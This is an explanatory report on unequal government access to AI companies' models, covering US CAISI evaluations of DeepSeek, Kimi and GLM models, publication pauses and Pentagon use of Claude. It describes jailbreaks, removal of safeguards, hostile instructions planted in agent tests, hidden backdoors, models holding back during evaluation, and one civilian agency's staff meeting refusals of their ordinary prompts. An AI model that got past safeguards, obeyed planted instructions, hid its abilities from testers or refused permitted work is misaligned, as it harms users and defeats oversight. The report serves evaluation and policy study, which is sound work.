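# Unequal government access to AI companies' models and its effect on fair oversight

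## What a government can know about an AI model, and how

Governments learn about companies' AI models by testing them, using them, and reading what the developers disclose, but they learn more about some developers' models than others. US officials have tested some American companies' models before release and with the safeguards turned off. For other companies' models, several of them Chinese, they have had only the access available to any customer or downloader. Governments also judge which models are dangerous, choose which companies may sell to the state, and occasionally order a model off the market. This raises the question of whether they can make these decisions fairly when their knowledge is so uneven.

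### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to produce text, code or other output. It stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable of its day. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier models by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Any fixed list of frontier developers for a government to examine will therefore become outdated, because a company can drop out if its models stop improving and a newcomer can qualify with a single release.

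Developers add safeguards to their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines safeguards as protective measures intended to prevent harm. In practice, these are mostly training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, plus separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets past the safeguards. A government may therefore know a good deal about what a model can do but little about how hard it is to make the model do it, or the reverse.

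Most leading American models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's servers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

An evaluation is any exercise that measures a model's properties. To measure hacking ability, for instance, testers might have the model attack a simulated company network and count how many steps of the attack it completes. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to perform at its best. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that the testers set it up badly.

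### The ladder of access

How much an evaluation can show depends on how much access the examiners have to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (asking questions and reading the answers), white-box access (examining the model's inner workings) and outside-the-box access (seeing documents, data and the developer's own test results). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions. With some simplification, the levels of access can be ranked from lowest to highest.

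At the lowest level of access, a government agency can test only the public product. Testing shows how the model behaves for ordinary users, with safeguards in place. It shows much less about the model's maximum capabilities, because safeguards can hide them and query limits may leave too few results for statistical confidence. The findings also come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

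Early access lets a government ask the same sort of questions before a model is released. This is useful mainly because the developer still has time to make changes. Brundage and colleagues cite British and American government tests that found safety problems, which the developers addressed before launch. However, the model may keep changing after testing, so the public may get a different version from the one tested.

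Testers can learn more from a version with the safeguards removed, often called a "helpful-only" model, because they can no longer mistake a refusal for an inability. If they can also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, they have a better chance of telling whether it failed or held back. CAISI, the US government's civilian testing body, said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply the government with versions without safeguards. But the testers are still only asking questions, and they can try only a small fraction of the possible ones. Charnock and colleagues judge this kind of testing unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

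Access to a model's weights makes different tests possible. Even with partial access to a model's internals, testers who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word need fewer trials to estimate how often it succeeds, and those who can retrain it on their own data may bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. With full access, testers can read and alter the model's internal activity while it works. Research on open models has uncovered dangerous abilities this way that questioning had missed. For closed models, this level of access is largely theoretical. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model.

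A government can get the weights of an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. If a Chinese company publishes its model's weights, the US government has them immediately, even if it has never dealt with the company, while an American company that cooperates closely with the government may never hand over its weights.

Internal logs and safety records can show what happened inside the company, which studying the model's weights cannot. Brundage and colleagues list what a developer could give examiners access to: system logs, records of computing use, incident reports, board minutes, emails approving a release, and interviews with staff. An examiner can use these to find out whether the safeguards a company describes are really running, what has already gone wrong, and whether the company is using a stronger, unannounced model internally. Even then, it is hard to be sure that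 the company has left out nothing important.

The last level of access is long operational use, where the government is a customer. Over months of daily work, staff learn how often a model errs on real tasks, how its behaviour changes after an update and how the supplier responds when something breaks. Testers with only a week cannot see this, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. But staff who use a model to plan shipments are not trying to make it design a weapon, so they may learn little about the worst it could do. In the United States, this knowledge will probably accumulate in the national-security agencies, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced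 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. An agency could use a model for years without ever seeing it with the safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can substitute for another.

### When access comes, who has it and what they may pass on

The time evaluators get with a model matters about as much as the depth of their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the American developer Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems. Extensive technical documents are also of little use if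 nobody has time to read them.

It also matters which part of a government has the access. The agencies that come up most often are these:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which went by the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); a headline in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives its initials as CAISSI.
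- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and breaks codes for the United States, and since Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 its director decides which models cross a classified threshold of hacking ability.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure to protect theirs.
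- The US Department of Defense, which also uses the name Department of War, buys models and puts them to military use.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.
- The AI Office of the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

These bodies look for different things and keep different information secret. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the decision under the June order falls to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. What one agency learns may not reach the next, although CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who can take part in its evaluations. Saying that the government knows something therefore means that some people in some office know it, and those people may leave. Khanna (2026), a Democratic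 congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that one CAISI head had been ousted after four days in April and another had resigned in July.

Confidentiality also limits what an agency may repeat. Developers have reason to insist on it, since details of a model's design are commercially valuable to rivals and details of its weak points are useful to attackers. Access under the June order comes with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's summary. Classification is a further barrier, because the people best placed to use a finding, including engineers at the company that developed the model, may not have the clearance to read it.

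### Knowledge, power and publicity

Knowing about a model, having legal power over it, and telling the public about it are separate things. In the summer of 2026, there were cases in the United States of each without the other two.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a model called Kimi K3 and announced that the weights would follow by the 27th. On the 23rd CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. The two governments could publish this finding, but they had no evident means of stopping a company in China from releasing the weights a few days later.

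The situation was nearly the reverse for American models. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story that officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the June order into effect. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the Republican senator asked for publication to resume. So the government kept to itself knowledge that it had gained through agreements developers were free to refuse.

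A government can also have power over a developer whose models it knows little about. The review under the June order is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that stays out of the review could presumably still face such a demand, but officials would have less information when making it.

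### Three tests of fair oversight

Fairness needs an exact definition here. Three tests cover most of what developers and the public could reasonably ask for.

Fair oversight requires, among other things, that two models with the same abilities and equally strong safeguards get the same verdict, whoever made them, and whether or not the maker holds a defence contract or has quarrelled with the administration. A secret standard may still be even-handed, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what the standard is. Cooley contrasts the classified benchmarking under the June order with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information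 on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Another is that the chance of missing a danger should be similar across developers. Put as a probability, what should be similar is

P(examiners report nothing | the danger is there),

which testers call the false-negative rate. Suppose two companies' models have the same ten serious flaws. Examiners get the first model with its safeguards off and find nine. They get only the public version of the second and find four. The miss rates are 10% and 60%. The first company looks more than twice as dangerous as the second, an error that goes by the name of detection bias, while the second has six flaws that nobody in government has heard of. These figures are invented, but the Kimi K3 assessment had the same unevenness in its set-up. The agencies tested closed American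 models with system-level safeguards disabled. They ran only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted, and its overall score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than any other model's. They disclosed all this, which helps. (A government could also equalise the miss rates by examining everybody badly, so the test makes sense only together with some minimum standard.)

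The remaining test is whether a developer can see the case against it and respond. Evaluations can go wrong for reasons the developer is best placed to spot, such as a tool that the testers configured badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting them sway the conclusions. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves more to discretion, as it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company in daily contact with its examiners will probably hear about a problem early, while a company without such contact may first learn of it from a press release.

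To meet the second test, a government needs a similar chance of catching a danger in each developer's models. It can scrutinize some developers less than others, because weak models need less testing. If a model fails the easy hacking tasks with its safeguards off and competent people operating it, there is little point in testing it for a month on the hard ones. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, and the deepest access only for models that are a large jump in ability. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic level of assurance for frontier developers generally and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

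The level of scrutiny should depend on the model, not the size of the company, because a frontier model poses the same dangers when a firm of fifty people develops it. If the developer plans to release the weights, there is a case for examining the model more closely beforehand, because nobody can undo the release. The *Singapore Consensus* lists deliberate retraining for harm among the tests to run first. A large developer will usually have more to examine, including more products and more systems that it uses only in-house. It will also have staff to spare for the examiners, but a small firm may not, so the same demand for access can be a much greater burden on the small firm.

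## Testing by civilian agencies, with and without the developer's help

CAISI, the main civilian tester of AI models in the United States, tests American companies' models, often before release, under agreements the companies choose to sign, but it tests Chinese models without any agreement, usually by downloading them once they are public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

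### The agreements with American developers

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judges that the core work stayed much the same: testing whether models help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. In autumn 2026 the office got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

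On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do joint research. CAISI also said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

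Anthropic's agreement with CAISI stayed in place despite a serious dispute between the company and the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work. Two lawsuits over the dispute were still open when CAISI confirmed the new terms. So a company can lose its standing with one department and still keep its testing relationship with another, at least for a while.

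The five companies aren't the only major American developers of large models, although Tom's Hardware counted them as every major American frontier lab. Neither the 2024 agreements nor the May announcement includes Meta or Amazon, which also train large models, though either company could have signed later or without publicity. The agreements don't include any Chinese developer either. OpenAI and Anthropic had a head start of about 21 months over the three companies in the May announcement, so CAISI has probably had more practice with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

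### How an evaluation runs

CAISI can test a cooperating developer's model without having its weights. For the comparisons in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it sent questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It tested them with their system-level safeguards (the filters) off, but their refusal training stayed in place, so they might still have declined some tasks. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, so CAISI may have run some unpublished tests with fewer safeguards in place.

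The testers then give each model the same tasks, the same software for using tools and the same budget. One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how far it gets along a scale of 16 markers, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

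CAISI tests safeguards separately, using the public version of the model with its filters on. It submits 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks works best. It also asks sensitive questions about biology. To test agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), it hides hostile instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and counts how often the agent follows them.

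Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This helps because a computer scientist may not be able to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would be of use to anyone. CAISI's announcement does not name the taskforce's members. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a description of the renamed office, lists the agencies the office is to work with on evaluations, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

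The agreements also support testing in classified environments, although NIST describes the office as the lead only for unclassified evaluations. Under the June order, the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA, rather than the office, develop and maintain the classified benchmark for hacking ability.

After testing, the testers tell the developer what they found. OpenAI has said that its work with NIST yielded insights about two novel vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. This helps developers because government experts look for holes in their products before criminals do. But CAISI describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements", and the company decides whether to fix a flaw that CAISI reports.

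CAISI counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 but gave no breakdown by developer. Forty evaluations spread evenly over five companies would be a fair basis for comparing them, but if thirty were of two companies' models, the total would be little guide to the other three.

### DeepSeek and the first public comparison

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The first such study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

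CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. The differences in security were much larger. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

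Lutnick said in the release that the report showed "American AI dominates". But CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in the methods and declined to assert that any model was superior in general, according to disclaimers quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates DeepSeek lags*.

Eric Hartford, a developer, attacked the report more sharply in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He argues that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Meta's Llama, because open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. He also objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks, and that CAISI looked for Chinese bias in the models but not for American bias.

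The first objection is partly wrong, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. But the press release gives one combined figure of 8% for the American models, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's carelessness and how much from open release. The complaint about bias is limited but seems right. A test for one government's narratives can show that a model repeats them, but not that other models are neutral.

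### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model up to that time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

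The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, went further into method. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

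A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving any given task.

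According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, this put the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests, as these scores show:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
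| SMT 2025 (public) | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the American models on the first three tests and falls far behind on the others. One possible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests that everyone can see. However, the hacking puzzles are public too, and the gap there is as wide as on the hidden tests, so V4 Pro is probably also weaker at this sort of work. (CAISI estimated its hacking score from only a subset of the puzzles.)

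Hartford's objection to private benchmarks also applies here, because two of the three results that count most against DeepSeek come from tests that outsiders can't freely inspect. But if CAISI published the questions, the next generation of models could be trained on them. CAISI reduced the grounds for suspicion by committing to the set of benchmarks before seeing the results and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own reported scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported in DeepSeek's favour that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 release had emphasised DeepSeek's higher costs.

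The report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is similarly mixed. CAISI found in July 2026 that the model's general ability matched that of an American model from December 2025 and its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. None of the publicly known attacks in the agent test hijacked it. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did but less often than other Chinese models.

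Kimi K3 followed the same month. UK AISI and CAISI reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, quotes the assessment as ranking GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It also reports Anthropic's simulated tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with enough computing power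 can download GLM-5.3 and check Anthropic's figures for that model.

### What downloaded weights leave unknown

Downloading a model gives the tester considerable control. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own cloud servers, so the developers couldn't watch the questions, limit their number or change the models partway through. CAISI could also have retrained the models to stop refusing, but it chose not to test any version altered this way. It therefore describes its findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

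Without the weights, testers have less control, and CAISI and its British partner could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3.

Even with the weights, the testers had to work out things that a cooperating developer could have told them. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version Z.ai served to its own customers. For the mathematics tests, it used an answer format that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai's public documentation was good enough in this case, but testers might underrate a poorly documented model and never find out.

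The comparison of safeguards is also limited because CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, so it does not show how carefully Z.ai screens that service's customers. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters, as anyone running the weights themselves would get them. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between a subscription to an American model and its own copy of GLM-5.2.

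Weights also contain no readable record of what data the developer used, what problems it noticed during development or whether it fixed them. According to NIST, CAISI's job includes looking for backdoors in foreign models, but a backdoor may stay hidden until someone happens to enter the input that triggers it. Training records and interviews with staff would help, but CAISI has no evident way to get them from a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

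CAISI's estimate that China trails by eight months is based on a comparison of public models, so it would not account for a much stronger model that a Chinese developer was keeping for its own use. American developers may also be holding stronger models back, but CAISI has tested some unreleased American models.

Finally, the findings come late. CAISI published its assessments 31 days after GLM-5.2 became available, 34 days after GLM-5.3 did and 36 days after Kimi K2 Thinking did. By then, a developer could fix a problem only in its next model.

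### Detailed reports on one side, near silence on the other

The public has learned much more about CAISI's tests of Chinese models than about its tests of American ones. The Chinese models get their own reports, which detail their refusals, weaknesses and supposed political leanings, while American models appear mostly for comparison.

The GLM-5.2 report also includes hacking scores for American models, among them Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. But the report does not describe any flaws that CAISI found in the American models before their release, or what the developers did about them.

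Commercial confidentiality and the risk of helping attackers explain some of this difference. They are reasons to withhold details or delay publication, but weaker reasons to publish no assessment at all, especially when CAISI has already published scores for some of the same models in a report on a Chinese competitor.

The office's instructions also give it more reason to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models than in American ones. NIST says the office's job includes, besides testing, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Its staff may still measure accurately, and the mixed verdicts on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 suggest that they try to.

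In June 2026, CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the order, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The order reportedly came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There also seems to have been a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought that the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results within the government. This account comes from unnamed sources, and the White House said only that many agencies contribute to its AI agenda.

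On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd sent a letter asking for publication to resume (Budd 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted CAISI to be able to work alongside it. He argued that open findings help other researchers, but his main example was the DeepSeek reports, which he valued because they help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not ask specifically for reports on American models.

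CAISI published again three weeks later, when NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. In early December NIST was still listing new work, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, open for comment until February 2027. ABC News's statement in November that the office had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. But every single-model assessment on NIST's list since June is of a Chinese model. It isn't clear whether officials exempted Chinese models from the pause or lifted it altogether.

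Some findings reach the public through private partners. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has had a joint research agreement with the office since February 2025. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government had chosen the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. FedScoop's report on the results doesn't give scores for individual models, so readers can't tell from it which companies' models did worst.

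### Who runs the office

Fair testing also depends on who does it. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director and lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in open dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the post.

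The worry has some basis, because someone who has just left a company may still think well of its methods and people, even after selling their shares. But most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a frontier developer, so an office that refused to hire any of them would have trouble doing its work. The usual remedy is for the official to stay out of decisions about the former employer. The reports also mention no objection to Burns's time at OpenAI. If ties to a developer disqualify a director only when that developer is out of favour, the rule does not protect impartiality, and the staff who test the developer's models will notice.

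Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and one report said the appointment had always been temporary, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Arvind Raman, who still heads NIST, became acting director. PYMNTS also reports that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies behind Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

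By November the office still had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Both could be right, but if the critics are, the office has little legal protection because Congress has never established it by statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to do so in June.

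## What defence and intelligence customers learn about the models they buy

CAISI only tests models, whereas the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use some of the same ones every day. These customers see how well a model handles secret material and real tasks, but only for the companies they buy from. The Pentagon's suppliers changed abruptly in 2026, when it forced out Anthropic, whose model it had used longest on classified networks, and made agreements with eight other companies.

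### From vetting to daily use

The fullest public account of how defence and intelligence customers buy a model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its removal. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 27 August, describes how Anthropic's model Claude reached military networks. The details of the testing come from an Anthropic executive's declaration, but the government did not rebut them and used some of them in its own argument.

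The Pentagon vets an AI company before it examines the company's model. Its security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. Such vetting covers who owns and runs a firm and how it protects secrets, whereas CAISI's published assessments are only of models.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers run acceptance tests on every new Claude model. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. The method is much like CAISI's, but military testers can presumably use tasks closer to the work analysts and planners will give the model.

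Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, which installs it. The Pentagon grades its cloud networks by "impact level", with level 5 for sensitive unclassified data, level 6 for classified data and level 7 for top-secret data, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model stays the same until someone replaces it. The Pentagon therefore knows it is running the version it tested. CAISI has no such assurance about a model that the public uses through the developer's servers.

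Government customers learn how a model behaves with fewer restrictions when it is adapted to their work. Since March 2025 national-security users have had their own versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, under a usage policy that allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. OpenAI, Google and xAI lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was also starting to use frontier models tuned for military tasks. Findings about these versions may not apply to the public ones that CAISI has evaluated, or vice versa.

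Daily use produces far more records than any test can. In five months, more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, and wrote tens of millions of prompts. Claude Gov also records risk scores for the prompts it receives. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores, so the customer holds evidence of misuse and error that the developer lacks. One of Axios' sources said instead that Anthropic had enough visibility to be confident that the military followed its rules, but another doubted it. The Pentagon can learn from the logs only if someone reads them, and there is no public sign that it studies them for safety.

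When a model fails in service, the customer complains and the supplier looks for the cause. The only such case in the order happened at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the staff's prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the model to do the agency's work. The public knows almost nothing about failures on classified networks. Anthropic says that its government customers gave only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this in court.

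Customers can also learn from the company's engineers who hold security clearances. These engineers can see a problem in its classified setting and may recognise the cause, because they know how their company trained the model. But they can't share the details with colleagues who lack clearance.

### Why civilian testers don't get this knowledge

CAISI can imitate the acceptance tests, but it does not appear to have access to the prompts and answers from classified work, the risk scores, reports of failures during operations, or what cleared engineers found when they investigated.

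Classification is the most obvious obstacle to sharing these lessons. A model's mistake may be mundane, such as a wrong date in a summary, but the prompt that caused it reveals what an intelligence agency was looking for. The agency therefore has to keep the log secret even when the lesson itself is harmless. Experts from other departments can pass on some lessons when they join CAISI's evaluations, but their general impressions are much less useful to a tester than ten thousand logged failures.

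Contracts may also limit what the Pentagon can share. It usually buys commercial software on the seller's licence terms, and a licence to use a model doesn't necessarily allow it to give another department a copy for testing. Public debate over the AI contracts has been about how the military may use the models, and has revealed little about whether it may share test results.

The two sides also have little incentive to share what they know, because they answer to different people and, in May 2026, were rivals for the same job. CAISI reports through NIST to the Commerce Secretary, and the Pentagon's testers report to the Defense Secretary. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* relays a Washington Post report that the administration was split over whether Commerce or the spy agencies should evaluate models first, and that Commerce officials were resisting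 a White House plan to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community.

### Who was inside, and when

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It did so through Palantir, a contractor that runs data platforms for the military.

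In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but it learned more about some of the companies' models than others. In early 2026 the Pentagon used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only for unclassified work, which one of Axios' sources described as making PowerPoint slides a little faster. Claude was still the only model on the classified systems.

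The Pentagon cut off Anthropic on 27 February 2026. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it in classified settings, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the start of May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle became the eighth. Some of these companies supply models, and others mainly supply chips or servers. Reflection develops open-weight models, which the Pentagon could inspect and retrain on its own. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorised to run on classified networks. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements.

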